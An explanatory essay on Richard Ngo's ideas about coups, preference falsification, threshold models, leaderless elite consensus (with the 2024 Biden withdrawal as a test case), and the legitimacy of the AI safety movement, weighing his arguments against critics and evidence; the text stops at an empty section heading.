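# Richard Ngo on political power, legitimacy and the transition to advanced AI

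## Coups, hidden opinions and tipping points

Richard Ngo is an independent AI researcher and philosopher who writes about how political power works and what advanced AI may do to it. He grew up between New Zealand and Vietnam, studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and machine learning at Cambridge, and worked until about 2020 as a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He then spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning before moving to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He dates his time there to 2021–2024, and told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that he was its in-house futurist. His most relevant essays here are "Power Lies Trembling" (2025), a review of three books; "Elite Coordination via the Consensus of Power" (2025), on how ruling groups act together; and "What just happened?", a 2026 series on relations between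 AI companies and people worried about AI's dangers.

In "Power Lies Trembling", Ngo argues that people often choose a side by guessing which side others will choose. A government or an orthodoxy can therefore survive long after most people have stopped wanting it, only because they expect others to keep supporting it. This idea recurs throughout his writing on these subjects. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) provides his theory of military coups, and Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) provides his theory of why people hide their political opinions. He also discusses Søren Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling*, which bears on how a person should act in such a world.

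### Three models of a coup

Narrowly defined, a coup is an attempt to take over a government by force or the threat of force. In Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, the political scientist Kim Yi Dionne reports Singh's count that 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67 percent in Latin America and 50 percent in Asia had at least one between 1950 and 2000. To find out why some coups succeed and others fail, Singh assembled a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide and conducted about 300 hours of interviews with participants. He spent a year in Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983, talking to soldiers from both sides. Most of his book covers seven Ghanaian cases and one Soviet case.

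Ngo thinks that most people implicitly hold one of two models of a coup. In the first, a coup resembles an election. People side with the rebels if they dislike the government enough, and the more popular side wins. This fits uprisings such as the Arab Spring, which began with little armed force. In the second, a coup resembles a battle. In the best-known version of this model, by the strategist Edward Luttwak, plotters win by acting secretly and quickly and capturing the points from which a state directs its forces. Singh rejects both models, because the first doesn't explain why hated dictators last for decades, and the second doesn't explain why plotters spend scarce troops on parliaments and palaces of no military value, or why more coups don't end in heavy fighting.

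Singh's alternative is the coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. Most of the officers he interviewed said their own politics had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to keep their soldiers alive and avoid a civil war, and the way to do both was to join whoever was going to win. Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that Singh formalises this with a textbook game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players prefer different outcomes but would each rather match the other than choose differently.

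An example with invented payoffs shows how expectations can outweigh preferences in such a game. Suppose an officer values a united army under the government at 2, a united army under the rebels at 1, and a split army at 0. Let p be the probability that his fellow officers join the rebels. Joining the rebels is then worth p to him, and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − p). If p is above two thirds, he should join the rebels even though he prefers the government. Everyone staying loyal and everyone rebelling are both equilibria, meaning that no officer gains by switching alone. A dictator whom almost every officer dislikes can therefore stay in office as long as each officer expects the rest to obey.

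Plotters have to shift everybody's expectations at once. Each officer must hear that the rebels are winning, know that the others have heard it, know that the others know he has heard it, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Singh illustrated it with Venezuela's failed 2019 rising in an interview that Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) reprints at length. Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader, announced the rising in a dawn video on Twitter. An officer who saw it could not tell how many colleagues had seen it too, and he had reason to think that few had, since following Guaidó's account would have marked a soldier as a traitor. Singh added in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed* that a viral post may reach 2 percent of a population over five days, while the whole military hears a broadcast at the same moment.

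According to Singh, the rebels seldom use their broadcasts to argue that their cause is just. They announce that they have already won or, where nobody would believe that, that they cannot lose. Singh calls this "making a fact". The announcement can succeed without persuading anyone. An officer who sees through the bluff should still join if he thinks his colleagues will fall for it, or even if he only thinks they expect him to fall for it. Each side is trying to make itself the Schelling point, the option people converge on without talking because each expects the others to pick it.

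A meeting can help plotters coordinate a coup, as a radio broadcast can. In Ghana in 1978, essentially all the senior commanders wanted to remove the head of state, Ignatius Acheampong, but they could not make this common knowledge because a gathering without him would have looked like a plot. Acheampong then sent one general a letter criticising the military's command structure. The general used it as a pretext for a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in Acheampong's office. Ngo notes that this method can work even when most people in the room oppose the coup. A few people speak confidently for it and ask whether anyone objects. Nobody wants to object first, and after the silence it is very hard to rally the opponents.

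Jerry Rawlings, a junior air force officer with no access to meetings of generals, carried out a successful coup in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed troops. The government helped him by broadcasting warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate, because any soldier could infer from them that it was afraid. Soldiers who hear such broadcasts amid rumours, without knowing how many others have joined, will find it easiest to stand aside, and each one who does makes the rebels look stronger.

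The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed even though the plotters had the rank and the firepower. They included almost all the senior members of the Soviet government, but they let Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, reach the Russian parliament. Yeltsin gave speeches there while his allies spread word that the coup was falling apart. According to Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the plotters became almost certain as a result that their own troops would disobey them, and they cancelled the assault on the parliament at the last moment. Ngo regards the three models as complementary and does not think this failure refutes the battle model. If the plotters had seized Yeltsin in their first strike, he would never have had a coordination game to win.

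### How well Singh's theory stands up

The attempted coup in Turkey, two years after the book came out, was a hard test of the theory. In July 2016 rebel soldiers captured the state broadcaster and had a statement read on air, much as Singh would have advised. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then spoke to the country on another channel through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer decide the outcome in a country with many channels, and that Singh was wrong to discount street protest. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh said the coup failed because the broadcast lacked credibility, since a newscaster read it out and nobody knew who was behind it. That is a fair point about Turkey, but it also shows how hard the theory is to refute, since one can find fault with almost any failed broadcast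 afterwards. Ngo makes a related complaint, that Singh is good on history but makes few predictions in advance. Ngo himself predicts that radio will stay important for coups in developing countries even where it is no longer the main source of news, because stations are few and listeners know what the others are hearing.

Orbach's other objection concerns ideology, which Singh thinks matters little once a coup has begun. In the plot against Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler lived. When word came that he had survived, the conspirators' assurances of universal support no longer sounded credible. In Tokyo in February 1936, a rising by junior officers seemed for some hours to be gaining ground, until the emperor, whom the rebels themselves regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down. Both cases fit the coordination game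 rather well, since each officer's estimate of what the others would do changed. But that estimate came from shared beliefs about who had the right to command, which no plotter could have created in a few hours. Rabinowitz goes further in The Strategy Bridge, suggesting that the ability to send a convincing message, or even to reach a microphone, may depend on whether soldiers and civilians already think the regime illegitimate.

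The statistics are weaker evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. Mitchell Sutton (2016), reviewing *Seizing Power*, points out that they rest on two correlations: coups led by higher ranks succeed more often, and the outcomes of past coups correlate with the outcomes of later ones. The first may arise simply because generals command more guns. Orbach objects that a sample starting in 1950 leaves out interwar Europe, China and Japan, and that seven of the eight case studies come from one country. There is also a selection problem. Francesco Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, likewise models coups as a coordination problem among elites, but argues that plotters strike as soon as the odds justify the risk of hanging. On that view, a success rate near one half reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is weak evidence about the regimes they attack. The detailed interviews, in which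 officers explain why they joined a side they did not favour, hold up best against these criticisms.

### Preference falsification

Kuran studies the everyday version of the guesswork involved in choosing a side in a coup. He distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express if nobody put pressure on them, from the public preference they actually convey. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition of preference falsification as the choice of a public preference that differs from the private one. People do it for what Kuran calls reputational utility, the benefit of standing well with others. A 1998 essay on Kuran, *The ever‐shifting psychological foundations of democratic theory*, summarises his argument that the amount of falsification depends on which groups have the power to punish dissent and reward conformity. Over time, arguments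 that nobody voices in public also drop out of private thought, which Kuran calls knowledge falsification.

In such conditions, a position can look secure even when it has few real supporters, because everyone counts the silent dissenters as believers. It can also collapse quickly. Once a few people speak out, doing so becomes less risky for the next person, which may set off a preference cascade, a rapid, self-reinforcing shift in public opinion. Kuran's leading example is the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. The New Republic's 1995 review, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quotes a Hungarian as saying a year after the revolution there, "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere."

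Ngo dwells on Kuran's application of the theory to race in the United States. Kuran argues that both slavery and segregation outlasted white support for them because white Americans who had changed their minds did not know how many others had done the same. He cites a 1970s study in which 18 percent of whites favoured segregation while 47 percent believed that most whites did. When change came it was fast. Within the 1960s the country went from government-supported discrimination to a ban on it and then, Kuran says, to discrimination in favour of black Americans.

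The argument relies too heavily on the survey figures. The study dates from after the major civil rights laws, so it cannot show what white Americans thought of one another just before those laws passed. It also measures pluralistic ignorance, the psychologists' term for mistaken beliefs about what other people think. Preference falsification can cause such mistakes, but so can out-of-date information. Kuran's own theory also casts doubt on the 18 percent figure, because by the 1970s open support for segregation could damage a person's reputation, and some respondents may have hidden it from the interviewer. The same doubt applies to a more recent example. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds Americans Are Underestimating the Country’s Overall Support for Diversity* (2025) describes five experiments by scholars at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with nearly 5,500 Americans.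 In the first, average support for 15 statements in favour of diversity was about 82 percent, while participants guessed 55 percent. The gap is large and in the direction Kuran would expect, but the averages alone cannot show how much of it comes from people misjudging their neighbours and how much from people misreporting their own views.

Kuran thought that people still hid their opinions after the 1960s. In 1995 he claimed that white Americans overwhelmingly opposed special privileges for black Americans but kept quiet for fear of being labelled racists. Ngo agrees, and argues that this fear kept affirmative action entrenched until the recent rise of Donald Trump's movement. But The New Republic's reviewer listed affirmative action in 1995 among the things already "under sharp attack", which fits poorly with the claim that the majority was afraid to speak.

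Scholars received the book warmly. Robert Frank (1996), in *The Political Economy of Preference Falsification*, called it splendid and thought most traditional economists could live with its model, even if many would have chosen a different one. Eric Rasmusen (1996), in his *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, placed it among the books that give one big idea the emphasis it needs, even though one could state the idea very briefly.

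### The threshold model

Ngo joins the two books with a simple piece of mathematics. He borrows his graphs from Eric Neyman (2021), in *Social behavior curves, equilibria, and radicalism*, and the model behind them goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. Each person has a threshold, the share of other people who must already be acting before that person will act. Let F(x) be the share of the population whose threshold is x or lower. F(x) is then the share willing to act when a share x is acting. If r(t) is the share acting at time t, the share at the next step is

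r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops where F(x) = x, which is where the curve of F meets the diagonal on a graph. Where the curve is above the diagonal, more people are willing to act than are acting, so the number acting grows. Where it is below, the number shrinks.

Some of these equilibria are stable and others are not. Suppose a small accident pushes the share from an equilibrium x* to x* + ε. At the next step the share is roughly x* + F′(x*)ε, where F′(x*) is the slope of the curve at x*. If the slope is below one, the disturbance shrinks at every step and the population returns to x*, but if the slope is above one, the disturbance grows and the population moves towards another equilibrium.

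Ngo uses the example of face masks. If 35 percent of people wear masks, about 50 percent are willing to, so the number rises to 50. At 50 percent, still more people are willing, and the climb ends at around 65 percent, where the curve crosses the diagonal. Neyman's curve has stable equilibria near 0, 65 and 96 percent and unstable ones near 25 and 90, so a town that starts at 24 percent ends near 0, while one that starts at 26 percent ends near 65.

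Granovetter gives the example of a hundred people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot unprompted, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. A small change can also have a large effect when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter found that with a mean threshold of 25, the number of rioters climbs slowly to about six as the standard deviation rises to roughly 12.2, then jumps to nearly a hundred just above that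 point.

The effect of persuasion can therefore vary widely. Neyman treats a good argument as something that lowers everyone's threshold by, say, 5 points. Usually that wins over a few percent of the population. But if the curve only just reaches the diagonal, the same 5 points can remove an equilibrium and change the behaviour of half the population, and a later push of equal size in the other direction will not restore the old state. Ngo adds that a speaker's main contribution is often social proof. The argument may convince nobody, but there is now one more visible supporter.

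For a coup, Ngo draws an S-shaped curve, with stable equilibria only where everybody backs one side and a very unstable one in between. In Granovetter's model, people respond to what others have already done, and he criticised game-theoretic accounts of riots for making everyone decide at once. To fit Singh's cases, x has to stand instead for the share that officers expect to join. This matters because a broadcast can change what officers expect without changing how many have joined. Suppose the tipping point is 50 percent and the rebels have 5 percent. If every officer comes to believe that 60 percent have joined, the share willing to join is F(0.6), which is more than 60 percent and enough to make the false report true.

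Ngo concedes that the model has several limits. It allows only support or opposition, though most people in a crisis commit to neither, and adding a third option can produce cycles with no equilibrium. It leaves out degrees of support and history, so a movement that has grown for months looks the same as one that reached its present size yesterday. It also assumes that everyone watches the whole population, when people mostly watch those around them. Several readers on LessWrong, the forum where he also posted the essay, liked the explanation but said they had seen the model before.

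Later work also weakens one lesson Ngo draws from Granovetter's model, that it shows in theory how a courageous individual can turn a society. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) note that Granovetter's paper contained no empirical test and that the people in his model follow their thresholds exactly. They reran the model with people who occasionally act too early or too late. With a little of this randomness, the extreme sensitivity to who is in the crowd largely vanished. If someone else is likely to act before their threshold is reached, the outcome depends less on the one person whose threshold is 1.

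Granovetter had already worked out that friendships within a crowd also change the results. If 48 of 100 people are rioting and all are strangers to him, a man with a threshold of 50 percent stays out. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of them rioters, and gives friends double weight, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. In simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, however, friendships usually stopped the riot from spreading, and the most common outcome was a single rioter. Generals and politicians mostly know one another, so the outcome among them may depend as much on who trusts whom as on how many privately want a change.

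## How elites move together without a leader, and how to resist them

Powerful people often back the same policies, avoid the same subjects and change course within weeks of one another, even without a common leader. In "Elite Coordination via the Consensus of Power", Ngo tries to explain how. In a coup, people have to guess only which side will win. Ngo extends Singh's and Kuran's ideas to situations where people must take positions on many related issues at once, each guessing what the others will support.

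His main example is what he calls wokeness, the progressive movement on race and gender that spread through American institutions in the 2010s. He thinks it had almost no leaders, nobody comparable to Martin Luther King, and that senior figures mostly followed it. He starts from the "cathedral", a term coined by Curtis Yarvin, a far-right blogger who opposes democracy. Yarvin claims that prestigious institutions such as newspapers and universities behave like a single organisation, although nobody runs them, because the same ideas win the competition for attention everywhere. Ngo agrees that they behave this way but rejects Yarvin's explanation. He argues that competition between ideas may explain how a belief spreads, but not why institutions that share it react to one another so quickly.

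Ngo and Yarvin both offer contested readings of recent American history. Ngo supports his with examples he picked himself, and he doesn't measure how uniform the institutions were. One reader on LessWrong objected that Yarvin merely dislikes the ideas that happen to dominate. Ngo replied that in the 15 years since Yarvin first wrote, the consensus "did kinda go insane", so Yarvin deserves some credit. The reader answered that it is always a safe bet that a dominant group will embrace a dangerous delusion, and gave McCarthyism and Lysenkoism as examples. The reader seems right, because such a general forecast deserves little credit when it comes true.

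### Why people enforce norms they dislike

Ngo takes the term "consensus of power" from the writer Ben Landau-Taylor and defines it as the norms that are common knowledge among a ruling elite. These norms include which factions to favour and which ideas count as respectable. The expectations of powerful people carry more weight, though he admits he can't yet define the weighting or say exactly who belongs to the elite. The resulting consensus can differ a great deal from what powerful people want on average.

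A norm guides both how people behave and whom they punish. Suppose a newspaper editor sees nothing wrong with a story that breaks a taboo. If she runs it, even colleagues who agree with her may shun her, because others might shun them for standing by her. So she turns the story down, and perhaps criticises a rival paper that prints it. Her colleagues then see one more person enforcing the taboo and become more convinced that breaking it is dangerous.

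To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose the editor loses 1 point in self-respect by enforcing the taboo. If she is lenient, she loses 5 points if her colleagues punish her, which she thinks they will do with probability q. She therefore enforces the taboo whenever 5q is greater than 1, or q is above 0.2. If everyone is in her position, universal enforcement sustains itself, and so would universal tolerance. If a public event lowers everyone's q from 0.9 to 0.3, they all keep enforcing the taboo, but a drop to 0.1 ends it at once.

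This covers a single norm and identical people. Ngo has no formal model of the consensus itself, in which many norms depend on one another and some people have more influence than others. He says that threshold models apply much less well there, and that he would like to find something better. Without a better model, it is hard to predict when a consensus will break.

Ngo calls the people who consistently uphold the consensus "apparatchiks". Another LessWrong reader objected that a Soviet apparatchik drew power from the party, while Western activists draw theirs from civil society, meaning people who associate freely. The objection only partly applies, since Ngo uses the word mainly for editors and officials who enforce norms, and less for the activists who make demands. But the word is still a poor choice, because it suggests a central party and Ngo's argument is that no such centre exists.

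Members of a conspiracy defer to leaders, so it can carry out complicated plans and change direction on command, but it depends on how much the leaders know and how far the members trust them. In a consensus, each person watches many others and adjusts, so the group takes in a lot of information and has no leader whose removal would stop it. But it is also short-sighted. Its members back a position only once everyone knows that the others favour it, so the group responds slowly even to facts that most of them have privately noticed, and it usually needs a conspicuous failure before it can correct itself.

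### The replacement of Joe Biden

The Democratic Party's choice of a presidential candidate in 2024 is the best test among Ngo's examples, because so many of the participants have since talked about it. In his account, leading Democrats each wanted Biden gone, but none wanted to be the first to oppose a sitting president. Biden's poor debate against Donald Trump on 27 June broke the taboo, and they joined in the criticism as soon as it was safe. Biden withdrew on 21 July, and the party settled on Vice President Kamala Harris. Ngo argues that any conspiracy strong enough to remove Biden would have picked a more electable replacement, and that the party converged on Harris because no better candidate was prominent enough.

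The months before the debate fit this account well. When Congressman Dean Phillips challenged Biden in the primaries over his age, he drew public ricidule, while others in the party privately shared his concerns. Dovere's *In new book, Kamala Harris says it was reckless* quotes Harris recalling that everyone repeated "It's Joe and Jill's decision" like a mantra. According to Mediaite's *Kamala Harris Does a Complete 180*, she also writes that she knew advice to drop out would look like "naked ambition" or disloyalty. This is first-hand evidence of the fear Ngo describes, although Harris wrote it after losing and had reason to explain her silence. Mother Jones' *The Most Eye-Popping Parts of Kamala Harris’ New Memoir* notes that she rejects the story of a White House conspiracy to hide Biden's infirmity.

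Biden's removal fits this explanation less well. If Democrats had only been waiting for permission, most of them should have spoken up soon after the debate. The first sitting member of Congress to call for his withdrawal did so five days after the debate, and the first senator did so on 10 July. By 19 July, more than 30 of the roughly 260 Democrats in Congress had joined them. Much of the pressure was private, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Biden’s exit galvanizes Democrats* calls it "an orchestrated effort" by party leaders.

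Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, denies having organised it. "I never called one person," she said in an interview reported by The Hill, adding that people were calling her. In August 2026 she said that she had only questioned Biden's polling and the conduct of his campaign, according to McCormick's *Pelosi Finally Reveals What She Told Biden Before He Dropped Out*. Nobody else can check most of what two people said in a private meeting. But Pelosi could also lead in public. On 10 July she said on television that it was up to Biden to decide whether to run, according to Brookings' *How did Kamala Harris wrap up the Democratic nomination in 32 hours?* (2024). The White House had already insisted that he was running, so many people took her to mean that he shouldn't. Everyone knew that everyone else had heard this remark from a trusted leader, so it had some of the effect that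 Ngo attributes to the debate.

*The Inverted Congressional Coalitions Behind Biden’s 2024 Withdrawal and Harris’s Nomination* (2026) provides the best statistical evidence. It examines when each of 263 Democrats in Congress turned against Biden and when each endorsed Harris. Biden's falling poll numbers drove the opposition to him, while members' own electoral risks had no independent effect. The study concludes that this was no palace coup. That supports Ngo against the conspiracy theorists, but it also suggests a simpler explanation than his, that members responded separately to the same bad polls without much guessing about what their colleagues would do. The timing alone can't show which explanation is right, because bad polls also made colleagues more likely to speak out.

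Democrats did plenty of planning for the succession. On 19 July, two days before Biden withdrew, about 50 state party officials agreed to rally their delegates behind Harris if he did, Brookings reports. Harris made 100 calls in 10 hours from a list drawn up in advance, according to the New York Times' *How Kamala Harris took command of the democratic party in 48 hours*. Biden endorsed her 27 minutes after withdrawing, which opened the way to the campaign's $96 million and its staff of 1,300. Jonathan Allen, co-author of the campaign history *Fight*, told AURN News that Harris had pressed Biden for the endorsement, warning that rivals would otherwise enter the race. Howard Dean, a former party chairman, called the result "a very well-orchestrated cascade".

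Yet Pelosi had led the push for an open primary, according to Fortune's *Top Democrats have not endorsed Kamala Harris* (2024). The Independent's *Obama unleashed ‘WTF’ rage at Pelosi for breaking ‘pact’* summarises a book by the journalist Jonathan Karl, in which she and Barack Obama agree that the party should not simply hand Harris the nomination. Pelosi still endorsed her within a day, and when Obama complained, she told him that the train had left the station. (A source close to Obama described the call as good-natured ribbing.) Congresswoman Jasmine Crockett said of some colleagues who had opposed Harris that "all of a sudden they love her", as National Review's *‘A Party Not a Cult’* (2024) reports. Honest Graft's *Biden Decides to Drop Out* (2024) argues that party leaders backed Harris because she was the obvious heir, acceptable to most factions, and they needed to avoid more infighting,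 not because they had suddenly decided that she was a wonderful candidate. In Ngo's vocabulary, being the obvious and widely acceptable choice made her the Schelling point.

So the evidence counts heavily against one group having controlled both steps, but it doesn't show that the party moved without leaders. Several groups made plans, and the one around Harris won by making her victory look settled before anybody could organise an alternative. This resembles Singh's plotters announcing that they have already won more than it resembles thousands of editors each guessing at a taboo. Ngo's argument from electability is also weak, because people who can force a president out can't necessarily install a successor, and those who planned for Harris presumably wanted her.

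Political scientists had described this kind of power before Ngo did. The Connector's *And You May Ask Yourself, How Did We Get Here?* explains Biden's fall through what Daniel Schlozman and Sam Rosenfeld call the "party blob", a shapeless collection of donors, officials, consultants and commentators. The reader who disputed Yarvin's merits said that the humanities had already covered the subject exhaustively, and that ruling classes have always formed in institutions that turn out similar people. Ngo replied that he wasn't surprised to be reinventing old ideas. He wanted concepts that explain present-day politics, draw on game theory and connect with his thinking about intelligence. That is a reasonable aim, but he has yet to supply the game theory for the consensus of power.

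### Blind spots and overreach

One good piece of evidence can destroy a conspiracy, but a consensus may leave no such evidence because nobody gave an order. A person who describes its subtler workings can also easily sound paranoid. Ngo therefore proposes two other tactics.

One way to resist an elite consensus is to act in its blind spots, where its members have not yet formed a common view. Ngo's example is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Buying a social media platform was such an unusual way to seek political power that Musk's opponents had no agreed response, and their advertising boycott came too late. Ngo puts their losses at ten or more times the $44 billion price, but doesn't show how he reached that figure. He adds that people overestimate the danger of acting because they imagine an organised enemy that will find a way to punish them. He thinks that with enough courage, they would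 discover that no individual enforcer can direct the consensus against them.

That reassurance is only partly convincing. Ngo himself mentions James Damore, David Shor and Emmanuel Cafferty, who all lost their jobs after accusations he considers flimsy. When many people punish someone independently, nobody has to direct them, and the victim can't negotiate with anyone to make it stop.

The other tactic, which Ngo compares to a judo throw, is to provoke overreach. A group without a leader has nobody who can call off a foolish attack. He thinks Democrats went on attacking Silicon Valley long after it had grown strong enough to hit back, and so drove many of its leaders to Trump. The risk is that the public fails to defend the target. Each successful attack then leads everyone to expect the next to succeed too. Anyone who provokes an attack therefore needs courage, a record clean enough to give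 the attackers no pretext, and the political skill to choose the right issue.

Ngo's model is Gandhi's Salt March of 1930, in which Gandhi walked to the sea to make salt in defiance of a British tax. Gandhi committed himself to nonviolence, announced his plans openly and picked a tax that was a good symbol of oppression. The march is a good example of provocation but a doubtful example of resisting a leaderless consensus, because British India had a viceroy who could decide whether to arrest Gandhi.

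Political skill has its own dangers. People who learn how a consensus works may start policing their own side for fear of provoking its supporters. They also tend to mistake conformists for believers, so they overrate the consensus's stability and try to nudge it when they could replace it. Ngo thinks most advocates of AI regulation made this mistake. They took positions that would sound reasonable in Washington, but when ChatGPT suddenly changed what people were willing to discuss, outsiders brought the risks of AI into mainstream politics.

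He uses "replacement" to mean a change in what gives people influence. For most of history that was military force, or in some centralised empires the favour of the emperor, whose courtiers competed to anticipate his wishes. Liberalism restrained force, and influence passed to those who could spread ideas. Social pressure kills far fewer people than war, but a group that relies on it can lose touch with reality, because people can enforce beliefs socially even when those beliefs don't work. Shared values can move people without reward or punishment, but a society that relied on values alone could not deal with those who broke its rules. Ngo proposes a "liberalism 2.0" as a remedy, which he had yet to design.

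### Deciding when everyone else is deciding

The last part of "Power Lies Trembling" is about a person who must choose before knowing what others will do. Imagine a woman deciding whether to join a protest against a hated ruler. The ruler will fall if enough people come, but if few come, he will jail or kill them. She can't simply estimate the turnout first and then decide, because the others are trying to predict people like her, with similar information and reasoning, which makes her own choice evidence about theirs. In the threshold model, her own threshold is part of the curve she is trying to estimate.

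Ngo concludes that causal decision theory, on which a person should pick the act with the best effects, is misleading here. He prefers either evidential or functional decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, given everything the choice indicates about the world. Under functional decision theory, they should choose as if they were setting the result of their way of deciding wherever other people share or predict it. Under either theory, the woman may reason that if she goes, others are more likely to go, even if none of them can find out what she chose.

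Suppose a potential protester values the ruler's fall at 10, whether or not she takes part, and joining a failed protest at −20. One extra protester makes no difference to the outcome, so under causal decision theory she should stay at home whatever the odds, because going only adds risk. Now suppose the chance of success is 0.9 given that she goes and 0.3 given that she stays. Under evidential decision theory, going is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and staying is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she should go. If the chances are instead 0.5 and 0.4, going is worth −5 and staying is worth 4, so she should stay at home.

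The argument therefore depends on how strong the correlation is, which Ngo doesn't estimate. It may often be weak, because a citizen already knows much of what she has in common with others, such as anger at the ruler, before she decides. Once she has allowed for that, she learns less about their choices from her own. Ngo also points out that people can see confidence in one another's faces and voices, but that is ordinary cause and effect, which causal decision theory already handles.

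### Faith and delusion

Ngo thinks that even with the right decision theory, nobody can reason all the way through a chain of predictions about predictions, so at some point a person has to commit. He describes three ways to commit, two of them from Kierkegaard.

The pragmatist adopts a firm conviction when it looks useful. This takes political skill and works up to a point, but others can tell that the conviction would change if the odds did, so they don't fully rely on it. The knight of resignation accepts the worst in advance and fights on without hope. He is dependable, but he finds it hard to inspire others or to plan for a success he refuses to imagine. The knight of faith sees the worst just as clearly and knows of nothing that could prevent it, but still believes that things will turn out well. Kierkegaard's example is Abraham, who prepares to sacrifice his son at God's command and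 still trusts that all will be well. Ngo's examples include Churchill holding out against Nazi Germany and Alexei Navalny returning to Russia.

Part of this is sound strategy. If everyone knows that someone will fight for a cause however few others join, they can plan around that. But they can plan around the knight of resignation too, so faith adds only hope, which is the source of the errors. One LessWrong reader compared the knight of faith to somebody who flips ten coins and expects twenty heads. The list of heroes also favours people who won. Navalny went to prison on his return and died there in 2024, with the government he opposed still in power.

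Ngo asks what separates faith from delusion, and finds no good answer in Kierkegaard beyond trust in God. He has no recipe either, but suggests that faith should come from positive motives, such as love, and attach to widely shared values, because others can then recognise those values in themselves and gather around them. They have much less reason to join someone acting out of personal fear. This may help to predict who will attract followers, but it doesn't show whether the cause is good or has any chance of success. The suggestion also fits Abraham badly. In Kierkegaard's telling, he cannot explain himself to anyone, which makes him an odd model for social coordination.

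Six months later Ngo added a postscript saying that he felt uneasy about having focused so much on popular revolt and had changed the essay's last sentence. Marching against an oppressive government can be admirable, he wrote, but it is also "very mob-like", and it doesn't ensure that the next government will be better, as many Iranian revolutionaries painfully learned. He now wanted faith directed towards building a just and well-governed coalition, though he wasn't yet sure what he meant by that. This changes his argument as well as his example, because many of those Iranians would have passed his original test. They acted out of love for their country or their religion, and millions of others recognised the same feeling in themselves.

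## AI risk as anarchy and as concentrated power

To replace a bad government, the members of a just coalition have to agree on who may give orders and why the rest should accept them. This is the problem of legitimacy. Power is legitimate when people accept it as rightful and do not obey merely out of fear. Ngo approaches the problem through his account of how influence passed from those who commanded armies to those who could spread ideas.

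In Ngo's account, liberalism spread because modern armies had made rule by force unbearable. Enlightenment thinkers proposed rules to restrain force, and people preferred arguing about religion to fighting more wars over it. Ngo thinks smartphones and social media have now made cultural power as excessive as those armies made military power. His extreme example is South Korea, where he thinks the culture is driving the country to extinction. He wants a "liberalism 2.0" to restrain culture as the original restrained force. It would have to be strong enough to rein in people who use social pressure, but spread without coercion so that it doesn't start another culture war.

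Those requirements are in tension. The original liberalism relied on courts and police to stop people fighting over religion, and Ngo doesn't say what would restrain an online mob. One LessWrong reader feared that people would accept such an idea only after a disaster on the scale of the Thirty Years' War. That fear fits Ngo's account of history, in which exhaustion with war made toleration attractive, because a culture war does far less harm to the people fighting it.

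### Looking like a power grab

Ngo had already raised the question of legitimacy with the AI safety movement (the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI). In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its concerns when awarding jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research and models from public release. He thinks it does this more than most advocacy groups, partly because its members judge actions by their consequences and feel that time is short.

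Outsiders can't check anyone's motives, and people often invent good arguments for taking power. So outsiders look at who would end up stronger, and they resist. Ngo says the results include criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of an accelerationist movement that favours open-source AI. He also expected the struggles to get harder, because as more people realise that control over AI is an important kind of power, the struggles will attract people who are extremely good at winning them.

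He recommended putting more effort into legitimacy, by informing the public or by designing ways to keep power dispersed even after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most kinds of thinking. He also wanted the movement to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI, since events will make them worry soon enough. In a later addition, he warned people against believing that it is their job to make sure things go well. People who believe this will try to control others, and when that backfires, they will become more anxious and try to control them more.

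Only part of this advice concerns legitimacy in the full sense. Ngo recommends informing the public because outsiders are less likely to see this as power-seeking, but a group can look modest while its influence grows. Mechanisms against concentrated power would do more for legitimacy because they would also constrain the people who designed them.

Ngo disclosed that he worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, and one reader found it glaring that he hadn't addressed his employer's pursuit of power. The post does say that AI companies are strongly power-seeking, but only in passing, because everybody knows it. A later reviewer scored the post zero and argued that Americans already sort themselves socially by party, so AI safety was bound to become polarised once it became prominent, unless the country changed its electoral system. The reviewer may be right about polarisation, but a movement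 still has to decide how to behave in a polarised country, and a reputation for grabbing power would hardly help it.

### Returns to talent and the growth of bureaucracy

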